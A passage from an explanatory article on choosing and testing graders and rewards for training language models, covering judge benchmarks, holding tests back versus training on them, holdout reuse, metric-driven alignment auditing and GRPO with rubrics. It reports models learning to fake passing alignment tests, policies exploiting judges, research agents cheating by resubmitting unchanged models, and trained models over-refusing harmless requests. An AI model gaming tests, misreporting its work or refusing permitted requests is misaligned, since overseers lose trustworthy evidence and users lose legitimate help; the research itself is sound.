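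The team also edited records of AI agents at work, 16 to violate the rubric and 16 to satisfy it. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 11 of the violating records and 15 of the satisfactory ones correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 14 and 12. Both were right on 26 of 32, but Claude passed more violations, which makes it the riskier source of reward. Three transcripts are too few to settle which model is the better judge, but they show why a developer should look at the two kinds of error separately.

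Stress tests also need to be checked. People had to correct 14 of the 16 agent records that a model had edited to introduce violations, partly because the model's safety training interfered with the editing. *MAWILE* (2026), another toolkit for testing judges, requires anyone who adds an alteration to specify which items it applies to, whether and how the verdict should change, and how to validate the altered text. Without these specifications, a developer may blame the judge for changing its verdict when a paraphrase has changed the meaning.

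### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Testing a grader on one's own prompts takes expert time, so many developers begin with a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three worse ones. The grader has to pick the good one, so random guessing scores 25%. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and "ties", where several answers are equally right. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same and both well above a wrong answer. If it strongly preferred "red", training would teach the policy to give that answer every time.

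On RewardBench 2, the best grader in 2025, a reward model with eight billion parameters, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench, which developers had begun to optimize for. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results in the models trained with them.

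Malik and colleagues tested whether the new version, RewardBench 2, predicts performance better. In one experiment, an unchanged model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The quality of the selected responses correlated strongly (0.87) with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores. *RM-Bench* (2024), an earlier benchmark built around subtle errors and style, had shown a similar relationship for code and mathematics. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to pick the best of several responses, but six of the seven tasks in Malik and colleagues' experiment have answers that a program can check, so the correlation may be weaker for essays or medical advice.

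Benchmark scores were a much less reliable guide to the results of training. Malik and colleagues trained a policy against each of 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization, an older method than GRPO. The benchmark helped to identify the poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, which scored roughly 60 points on a set of nine tasks, compared with 54.1 before training. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped because they had been built from a different starting model than the policy. Mismatched training prompts also hurt results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

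This advice is in tension with the worry about self-preference, which is a reason to choose a grader from another model family. The two findings concern different kinds of grader, and a learned reward model may be more accurate on text that resembles the output of the model it was trained from. A developer would have to test for both effects on the policy in question.

Another reason not to rely on the training result is that Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run. A reward model that improved the policy for a while and then ruined it would look as good as one that stayed reliable throughout.

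### Research proposals as a hard case

For some tasks, experts agree so rarely that it is hard to build a test set. To make TASTE, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5. Before any discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, little better than chance.

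The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Some had disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread the text. When the team kept only the revised judgements held with strong confidence, agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68%. The team also kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. A stricter comparison, using only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83%.

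Models did badly even on these pairs, which are the clearest cases. Anthropic's Fable 5 came first with 60%, compared with 48% when it used less reasoning. Every other model's score was indistinguishable from chance, including those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

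Baig and colleagues generated each proposal from a question and instructed judges not to dwell on how well the proposal answered it, but the models did so anyway. This caused some of their errors and would be especially harmful in a reward, because a policy trained on those verdicts would learn to answer the question closely, whether or not the research was worth doing. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions, but its overall score implies only about four correct verdicts on the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

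A reader of *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers, who had about ten minutes per proposal, and Fable 5, which used few tokens and no web search. More time might change the labels as well as the models' scores.

The labels also record what researchers preferred, which may differ from what would have worked. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) instead measured research judgement by results. Models designed a series of experiments on eight fixed problems, a separate coding agent ran them, and the score depended on how much computing the model needed to match the best human expert. The expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments on a given problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals, so this doesn't overturn the TASTE result. But it makes it harder to tell how much of the gap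 on TASTE comes from poor judgement by the models and how much from expert preferences that are a weak guide to good research.

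## Choosing which scores to train on and which to hold back

A developer who has tested several graders still has to decide which will reward the policy and which will only evaluate the result. Adding a score to the reward can improve training, because it may penalize faults that the other scores miss. But a high value on that score is then weaker evidence that the policy is good, because the policy was trained to raise it.

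### Discarding failures or penalising them

In March 2025, Matt MacDermott used a small calculation to argue that holding a test back is very different from training on it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a forum essay that leans towards training on more scores, recounts his argument. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) The calculation is about alignment, meaning that a model pursues what its developers intend, but it applies to any quality that a test measures imperfectly.

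Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, only 10% of which produce an aligned model, and a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it at the end. If the model fails, the developer discards it and tries another idea. Of 100 models trained this way, 10 are aligned, and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, compared with 10% for an untested one.

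The developer could instead penalise the model during training whenever it fails the test. If a tiny change to a misaligned model's weights is enough to make it pass, training will probably find that change, and a passing model will still have only about a 10% chance of being aligned. This 10% is a guess about what training would do, unlike the 50%, which follows mathematically from the assumptions.

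MacDermott compares the two strategies to ways of giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Passers-by who can translate a sentence when asked will mostly be French speakers, but a poster announcing the prize and the sentence will attract people who look up the translation.

Holding the test back doesn't help much if the test is weak and good ideas are rare. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several weak tests could add up to a strong one only if their errors were independent, and even then it would take seven tests of that quality to raise the chance above 50%.

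### When training on the test wins

MacDermott's result is an application of Bayes' rule, which is easiest to see in terms of odds. If A means that a model is aligned and T that it passes the test, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\text{not }A\mid T)} \;=\; \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)} \times \frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \text{not }A)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the base odds, the odds that a model is aligned before anyone tests it. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often aligned models pass as misaligned ones. In the example, the base odds are 1/9 and the ratio is 9, so the odds after a pass are even.

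A published reply to MacDermott points out that training on the test changes both factors. It will usually lower the ratio, because misaligned models learn to pass, but it may also raise the base odds, because some models may learn to pass by becoming better behaved. The table compares MacDermott's case with two in which training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%.

| Use of the test | Aligned, before testing | Likelihood ratio | Aligned, among models that pass |
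|---|---|---|---|
| Held back | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Trained on, still somewhat informative | 40% | 2 | 57% |
| Trained on, no longer informative | 40% | 1 | 40% |

With a base rate of 40%, training on the test is the better choice as long as the ratio stays above 1.5. If training raised the base rate only to 20%, the ratio would have to stay above 4. A developer would struggle to estimate either number, because that requires a better way of telling aligned models from misaligned ones.

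The ratio can also fall below 1, in which case passing is evidence that the model is misaligned. Suppose the test penalises a model for every mistake it admits. A mostly aligned model that admits small mistakes may score lower than a misaligned model that admits none.

Whether the base rate rises probably depends on when the developer applies the test. Early in training, a weak model may be unable to fake good behaviour, so pressure to pass could shape its later behaviour, whereas a capable model late in training may find it easier to fake good behaviour than to change. The rest of the reward also matters, because a small penalty for failing the test will change little if the rest strongly favours behaviour that fails. If the rest favours neither passing nor failing, the same penalty may be enough to teach a misaligned model to pass.

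Discarding models is also expensive. Only 18% of models pass in MacDermott's example, so the developer needs between five and six runs on average to get one that passes. If the developer can afford only three runs, there is a 55% chance that all three fail. In the table's second case, where 90% of aligned and 45% of misaligned models pass, the average is 1.6 runs. After three failures, the developer at least knows that it has no model fit to release, but this helps only if it is prepared to stop.

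The weakest assumption in the calculation is probably that the trials are independent. A reader of MacDermott's post expected the success of different ideas to be correlated, and the reply describes independence as very unrealistic. Training ideas come from the same research community and mostly modify the same kind of model, so they may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is evidence that none of the ideas works, so a pass after one failure gives only a 10% chance, and a pass after two failures about 1%. A developer who keeps trying until something passes gets no benefit from the test on average. Real ideas probably fall somewhere between full independence and this extreme, so a developer should trust a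 pass less after each discarded run.

The reply also suggests using test results to identify and drop bad ideas, instead of drawing ideas at random each time. Most developers already work this way, but it means the test results influence the next model even though they are never part of the reward.

### How a held-out test wears out

A held-out test result is normally guaranteed to fall within a known margin of the model's true performance, provided the model is independent of the test items. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why reusing the test breaks this guarantee. Once a developer has changed the recipe because of one result, the next model depends partly on which items happened to be in the test. Picking the best checkpoint of a run by its test score has the same effect on a smaller scale.

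The damage depends on how much information the test results reveal. If what the developer has learned from the test fits into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories of results, and the risk of a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ times the risk for a single fixed model. Dwork and colleagues designed a holdout that reveals very little. If a model scores about the same on the holdout as on the training data, the developer learns only that the scores agree. Otherwise, the developer gets the holdout score with random noise added.

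Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, go further and report only whether a new model beats the best one so far. With 5,000 test items, at most 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, their basic formula gives a margin of 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. With 1,000 items, the number of HealthBench conversations Mahmoud and colleagues used, the formula gives margins of 5.3 and 10.5 points, which are larger than most of the differences between checkpoints in that experiment.

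These margins are for the worst case, and overfitting has usually been milder in practice. A study of more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants submit models repeatedly and see their scores, found little overfitting to reused tests, according to a summary by Bertran and colleagues. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had earlier cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence of such overfitting. In 2019, another team built new test sets for two famous image benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new images, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over to the new ones.

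Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful recipes for developing models are too simple to contain much information about particular test items. They had AI agents develop models on eight datasets, then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the recipe in at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words. The fresh agent came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Agents told only whether each model was an improvement did at least as well as agents that saw exact scores.

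The protection disappeared when the team gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Fresh agents working from short descriptions reproduced none of those 38 results, so a developer could use the same procedure to check a suspicious gain.

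Poor measurement can also look like overfitting. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested AI research agents on 30 Kaggle competitions. When the agents scored their own work, they averaged the 57th percentile against human entrants after 24 hours and the 56th after 72. When a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden data, their average rose from the 72nd percentile to the 76th over the same period. The team used a second hidden set to choose the final model, but choosing with the first set worked almost as well. They conclude that lucky data splits and faulty scoring code, more than memorisation, explain the declines that earlier researchers had called overfitting.

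A program can score all of these tasks, so the evidence is mostly about luck with particular items. With a non-verifiable score, repeated comparisons can also favour recipes that exploit the judge's mistakes, and using new items doesn't prevent this if the same judge marks them.

### What developers learn from repeated tests

A test can also become less useful because developers learn what kind of task it contains, even if they never see the same item twice. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang et al., 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator, who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer who wants a high score. The developer has no reason to train for anything else if the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks. But if the evaluator draws a task at random from a private set, the developer does best by preparing for everything that might come up, possibly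 including tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

A score based on one task is very noisy, however. With k tasks per round, the variance of the score is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance of the model's results across tasks. But the developer sees those tasks afterwards, and after t rounds has seen kt of them. In the paper, the upper bound on the loss to society grows in proportion to

$$\frac{kt}{kt+|F|},$$

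where |F| is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks and four per round, the bound reaches half its maximum after 100 rounds. With 32 per round it gets there after 12 or 13, and in return the typical error in the score falls by a factor of only 2.8.

The remedy is to keep finding and adding neglected tasks. In a simulation with 400 items from a knowledge benchmark, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never changed the mix, but peaked and then declined if the evaluator corrected a tenth or a fifth of it each round. An evaluator that updates quickly can therefore tolerate revealing more tasks. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default.

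The bound assumes that the developer starts with a good idea of what matters to society, and a private test is harder for outsiders to audit. Still, a laboratory could use the same approach internally. Its evaluation group could show the training teams results on a few items at a time, then retire those items and replace them with tests for faults that users have reported.

### The dispute over metric-driven alignment research

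Some alignment researchers want to select by scores much more than they do now. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, argues that the field suffers from having no agreed measure of progress. People who design model architectures can check whether prediction error falls, while alignment researchers often have to wait to see how others receive a paper. Newcomers don't know what to work on, and a few senior people have great influence over what counts as important.

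Marks proposes a way to measure progress in alignment auditing, the search for hidden faults in a model. An AI agent would investigate models in which researchers had planted faults. A new tool would count as progress if it helped the agent find more of the faults.

In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo objected that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people, and that metrics for such a poorly understood problem are bound to be bad. Ngo argued that major scientific advances bring new concepts, and nobody can specify in advance which numbers those concepts will improve. Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none but defended this one, arguing that solving a problem nobody else can solve is good evidence of a real insight.

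Ryan Greenblatt worried that the planted faults would not resemble the ones that matter, because current models are poor at concealing secret aims and testers can often expose them by observing their behaviour. Fabien Roger thought that building good test models was most of the work, and Marks estimated that the first took 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work. Because there was only one good test model, Marks's team used it both to develop their agents and to evaluate them, which Marks called "a massive no-no".

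A year later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tried metric-driven research on a large scale. It covered ten measurable failures, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small open model. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training, after which the agents saw the scores and tried again.

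The best methods reduced all ten failures. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison is biased towards the agents because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat.

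Chen and colleagues took more precautions against overfitting than most teams do. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and their score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test items. A monitor read their code before training, and a method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following.

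The team also kept the final test separate from the scores used for selection. Scores on the agents' benchmarks determined a shortlist, and scores on a benchmark hidden from the agents determined which method was chosen from it. The team then tested that method with Petri, which had not been used in the selection. In Petri, one AI invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the worst of it. The trained models showed less of the targeted behaviour than the untrained model for almost every failure, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

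Some of the paper's other results support Ngo's worry. When the team scored agents on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. In a similar experiment on harmful requests, some methods earned high scores by teaching the model to refuse more, which developers would not have seen from the score alone. One of the resulting models complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

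Even with several benchmarks, going from the middle of the ranking to the top seems to have brought little further benefit. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the worst-ranked deception method scored 8.1, a mid-ranked one 5.4 and the top-ranked one 5.7. For hidden instructions, the mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the top-ranked one 2.1. The team tested only four methods for each of these two failures, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

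The precautions had gaps too. Instruction following declined for all ten winning methods. In five cases it fell by 9.5 to 12 points, but the check was too imprecise to reject drops of that size. The team also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope that it would score higher by chance. Petri's judge and the graders for some of the benchmarks were all language models, so they may have missed some of the same problems.

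In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the winner was chosen by its Petri score. The resulting model scored 65% on Petri, close to the released model's 72%. Because the search targeted Petri scores, this result is weaker evidence of good behaviour than the Petri results in the main experiment.

The study supports Marks's view where researchers already have several good measures of a failure. Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference to their results, so the scarce human contribution may be choosing and building the benchmarks. The study doesn't settle Ngo's broader objection, because such agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no benchmark.

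### Dividing scores by their errors

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends training on some scores from a varied set and saving others for evaluation. The saved scores are less useful if they are wrong on the same responses as the training scores. A developer can estimate this overlap from the expert-marked samples used to test the graders.

Suppose experts have identified 100 answers that state a wrong dose of fever medicine, and the training judge misses 10 of them. Two other judges also miss 10 each, so all three look equally accurate. If the second judge catches nine of the ten answers that the training judge missed, it is a good choice for evaluation. If the third catches only two of those ten, it will approve most of the wrong answers that the training judge rewards, and the developer may as well use it in training. The sample should include high-scoring answers from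 a policy that has trained for a while.

When there are too few marked answers for such a count, the way the scores were produced is a rough guide to how to divide them. Scores from the same judge share that judge's mistakes even if the rubrics differ, and scores from the same rubric share its omissions even if the judges differ. Scores that share a judge or rubric should therefore be trained on together or held back together. The held-back scores must still measure the same quality as the training scores, or a disagreement between them will be weak evidence about whether training worked.

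For the fever answers, a developer might train on scores from a rubric judge and a program that catches overdoses. It could compare training recipes using a judge from another company with a separately written rubric, and save doctors' blind comparisons for the model it intends to release. If the doctors' verdict leads the developer to change the recipe, the next model needs to be tested on new conversations, ideally by different doctors.

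## Turning a score into a reward

After a developer chooses which scores to train on, the training algorithm has to turn each score into a change in the policy's weights.

### One step of GRPO

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the question about the toddler's fever, and the rubric judge scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. GRPO first measures how far each score lies from the group's average, in standard deviations. If rᵢ is the score of answer i, r̄ is the group's mean and s is its standard deviation, the answer's advantage is

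$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

The mean here is 0.45 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the advantages are about −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and +1.61. The training procedure then adjusts the policy's weights in the direction that increases

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\log \pi(y_i\mid x),$$

where G is the number of responses in the group. The best answer becomes more probable, the worst becomes less probable, and the two middling answers lose a little. GRPO also limits how far one update can move these probabilities. Because the comparison is always with the current group, the standard rises as the policy improves. An answer worth 0.6 would gain probability in this group but lose it in a later group that averages 0.7.

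Proximal policy optimization, the older method, needs a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the mean reward of a group of responses, so it needs several graded responses to every prompt.

Standardising also removes the overall level of the scores. For any one prompt, HealthBench's scoring rule and the one Mahmoud and colleagues use are linear functions of each other, so they produce identical advantages. A developer training with GRPO on rubric scores alone can therefore use either.

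Every token, or word piece, in a response gets the same advantage. If the 0.8 answer lists the warning signs and also digresses into the history of thermometers, the update reinforces both. Over many prompts, such digressions should get no net reinforcement, since they will appear in poor answers as often as in good ones. But if longer answers tend to score higher, for whatever reason, the policy will learn to write longer answers.

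### Ties and noisy grades

If all four answers score 0.4, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, although the developer has paid to generate and grade it. This happens most often with prompts that are very easy or very hard for the policy. Rubrics help with the hard ones because they give partial credit. Sixteen wrong answers to a maths problem all score 0 against the answer key, but a rubric can still separate those that set the problem up correctly from those that don't. The choice of judge also had a small effect in *QUBRIC* (2026), which develops training prompts and rubrics together. Groups in which every response passed or every response failed were slightly less common with a 235-billion-parameter judge than with the other judges.

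Near-ties may be worse than ties. Scores of 0.44, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so a gap of 0.02 between the best and worst answers moves the policy about as much as the gap of 0.6 in the first example. If the judge would order those four answers differently when scoring them again, the update is mostly noise.

The next table shows what can happen when the random error in the judge's scores is as large as the real spread between the answers. The errors are invented and have a standard deviation of 0.23.

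| Answer | Accurate score | Advantage | Judge's error | Score given | Resulting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −1.15 | +0.25 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.23 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −1.62 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.23 | +0.20 | 0.60 | +0.97 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +1.61 | −0.25 | 0.55 | +0.65 |

The worst answer gets no penalty, and training pushes two equally good answers in opposite directions. If answer quality and the judge's error are both normally distributed with the same spread, the judge ranks two answers in the wrong order 25% of the time. Averaging five independent grades per answer reduces this to about 13%, and averaging 25 reduces it to about 6%.

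Random errors in a judge's grades mainly slow training down, because they favour different kinds of answer on different prompts. Errors that always favour the same kind of answer add up over the run, and averaging more grades from the same judge doesn't remove them.

### One mark, a sum or a comparison

A developer with a rubric can have the judge mark each criterion and combine the marks with a formula, or show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark. With a formula, the developer decides how much an error such as a wrong drug dose lowers the score. An overall mark needs only one call to the judge per response, but it leaves the weighting of the criteria to the judge. It is also coarse, since sixteen responses given whole-number marks from 1 to 10 must include some ties, and most may tie if the marks cluster near the top.

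Gunjal and colleagues tried both in *Rubrics as Rewards* (ICLR 2026). They trained one policy on about 20,000 medical prompts and another on about 20,000 science prompts, using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt for 300 steps. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, with 7.5 criteria on average, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The formula version gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They also compared the untrained model, its instruction-tuned version, and policies trained on a fixed generic checklist, on a single score without a rubric and on a score relative to a reference answer.

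The overall mark guided by a rubric gave the best results, ahead of the formula. Gunjal and colleagues think fixed weights can be brittle. In a further test, removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Covering enough aspects of a good answer seems to matter more than weighting them precisely, although differences this small could be partly due to chance.

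The gain over a single mark on HealthBench was up to 31%. It probably came partly from the similarity between reward and test, because it grew to 50% when the team trained on HealthBench's own prompts. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was up to 7%. On that test, a language model graded an answer only when a program could not extract the chosen option, and the team shuffled the order of the options and averaged ten runs.

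Bhattarai and colleagues also found gains on tests unlike the reward. Their policy, trained with GRPO on rubrics drawn from scientific documents, improved on four reasoning benchmarks that they had not used to build the training data. But they compared the policy with the model before training, so the result doesn't show that rubrics were a better reward than a plain score.

Pairwise grading is a third option, in which the reward for a response can be the share of the other responses it beats. Giving 16 responses an overall mark each takes 16 judge calls, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Win rates also don't reflect how much better one response is than another. Four responses with a clear ranking get win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and therefore the same advantages, whether the best is excellent and the worst dangerous or all four are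 nearly identical. A developer can reduce the number of calls by comparing only two responses per prompt, which suits a different training method.

### Adding checks by program

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used that method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. They sampled all the pairs from the starting model, so the judge never graded behavior the policy learned during training. The policy therefore has less opportunity to exploit the judge than it does with GRPO, but it also gets less feedback on what it has learned.

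The checklists covered 130,000 instructions that real users had given to chatbots. For each instruction, small models wrote responses of varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model listed the ways a response could fail, with an importance weight for each. The same large model then scored two responses from the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 0 to 100 on each item, and the team averaged 25 scores per item for each response. When a program could check an item, such as whether a text contains a given word, the team averaged the program's result with the large model's score. The team kept the 40% of response pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item.

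With early versions of the reward, the policy learned to write an overview of the response instead of the response itself. To counter this, the team added one item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone.

The table compares the result with Skywork, a leading learned reward model, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. Higher is better in every row.

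| Benchmark | Before training | Checklists | Skywork | Judge without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict, per instruction) | 79.9 | 80.3 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 76.1 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 75.3 | 69.5 | 70.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 51.0 |
| AlpacaEval (adjusted for length) | 36.2 | 37.1 | 41.5 | 33.4 |

Only the checklists improved every row. The judge without a checklist lowered every score, even though it was the same model and also gave 25 scores per response. One reason may be that it missed gross failures. When asked to grade Spanish translations of a greeting, it gave full marks to both a correct translation and a string of garbled text.

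As with HealthBench, the largest gains came on tests that resemble the reward. InFoBench and FollowBench, like the checklists, break an instruction into separate requirements. The gain on IFEval, which mostly tests requirements a program can check, was only 0.4 points on this measure. Skywork did better on both tests of general conversation, so the paper's title is accurate for following detailed instructions but doubtful elsewhere. Skywork was also much better at picking the preferred response on the first RewardBench, which is further evidence that such accuracy predicts training results poorly.

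The program checks had mixed effects. Removing them lowered the FollowBench score from 75.3 to 73.8, and removing the judge instead lowered it to 73.6. But when the team started from a model without instruction training, removing the checks raised the score from 51.7 to 55.3.

Averaging also weakens the program's check, because a response that fails it can still earn up to half the points for that item if the judge mistakenly scores it well. That may not matter much for a missing keyword, but for an overdose of fever medicine the developer would do better to let the program's result override the judge's.

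Rubrics can also supplement an answer key. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning steps, which a reward based only on the final answer would miss. GRPO standardises each prompt's scores separately, so a developer can also put maths problems and essays in the same training batch, even if their scores use different scales. But a group of essays whose scores differ mostly because of noise can then change the policy as much as a group of maths answers that a program has graded without error.

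### Research plans and the KL penalty

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans. Of the experiments with rubric rewards described here, theirs checks most carefully whether people prefer the result. The real test of a plan would be to carry out the research. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal, a reference plan and a list of things a good plan must include. A second model cut each list to ten items. The machine-learning part of the data has 6,872 training goals, each from a different conference paper.

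The policy was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge was a frozen copy of the same model. The copy can plausibly grade the policy's plans because it sees the rubric and the reference plan, while the policy sees only the goal. For each rubric item, the judge checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and not wasting effort, and listed any that it violated. An item counted as satisfied only if the list was empty. The team also told the judge to name a plan's weaknesses before grading it, because local models were otherwise too lenient.

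Because early runs produced longer and longer plans, the team subtracted 1 from the reward if the final plan exceeded 750 words, but let the policy reason at any length. A perfect plan over the limit would score 0, the same as a worthless plan of acceptable length.

These runs used GRPO with eight responses per goal and no KL penalty. Many other recipes include this penalty, which replaces the expected reward with

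$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second expectation is the KL divergence. It is zero while the policy behaves like the starting model, and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the starting model would rarely have written. With β at 0.05, a response that has become ten times as probable costs about 0.12, roughly what a response loses by missing one of eight equally weighted criteria.

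The penalty limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. In a test with a smaller, 4-billion-parameter policy, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the plans satisfied 12.0% of rubric items before training, 23.3% after training with the penalty and 29.7% after training without it. Claude's scores are better evidence than a rise in the training score because Claude did not supply the reward, although it had helped select the rubrics. Goel and colleagues also read some of the plans and found more specific detail, fewer unsupported claims and no obvious reward hacking. In the main run without the penalty, the 30-billion-parameter judge's scores kept rising after Claude's had stopped improving, so the team used the checkpoint from step 100.

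Both parts of the grading helped the same small policy, which scored 20.9% without the rubrics taken from papers and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Training the policy to imitate the reference plans lowered its score to 3.4%. The resulting plans copied the style of the reference plans, down to the same first word, but failed to meet requirements stated in the goal.

In the final check, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans that the 30-billion-parameter model wrote before and after training. Three experts assessed each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons (plus or minus about five points), and the plans' average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10 after training. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's plan for two.

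| Question to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better addresses the requirements? | 77% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73% |
| Which is more thorough and sound? | 73% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 44% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36% |

The gains and losses follow the reward closely. It favored plans that covered the requirements, and the plans covered them better. It was also supposed to discourage wasted effort, but the judge was poor at detecting it, and rated cost-efficiency as improving during training while Claude rated it as getting worse. The word limit kept the plans from getting longer, but they still became more complicated. A research supervisor might accept more complexity in exchange for better coverage, since an assistant's plan is easy to trim, but that trade would be worse if an AI agent carried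 out the plan unsupervised.

The experts judged plans, not results, so their 73% figure for outcomes is a prediction. They also rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan, which supports the extraction method. The evidence for the medical plans and the other scientific fields is weaker because it comes only from a panel of three leading models. On the machine-learning plans, the panel's majority verdict agreed only modestly with the experts' (Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

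### What the judge costs

Grading can take far more computing than training. Viswanathan and colleagues needed 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors to grade their response pairs, but only about three hours to train each model. Taking five scores per item instead of 25 cut the grading time to 40 hours. Results on IFEval and InFoBench were about as good, but results on FollowBench, which has harder and more ambiguous constraints, became less consistent.

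A small commercial judge can be much cheaper. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, includes a training run in which Gemini 3 Flash graded eight responses to each of 32 prompts at every step. With an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt, the 50 steps required about 95,000 verdicts, which cost about $12. Longer responses, or a judge that reasons before each verdict, would cost more.

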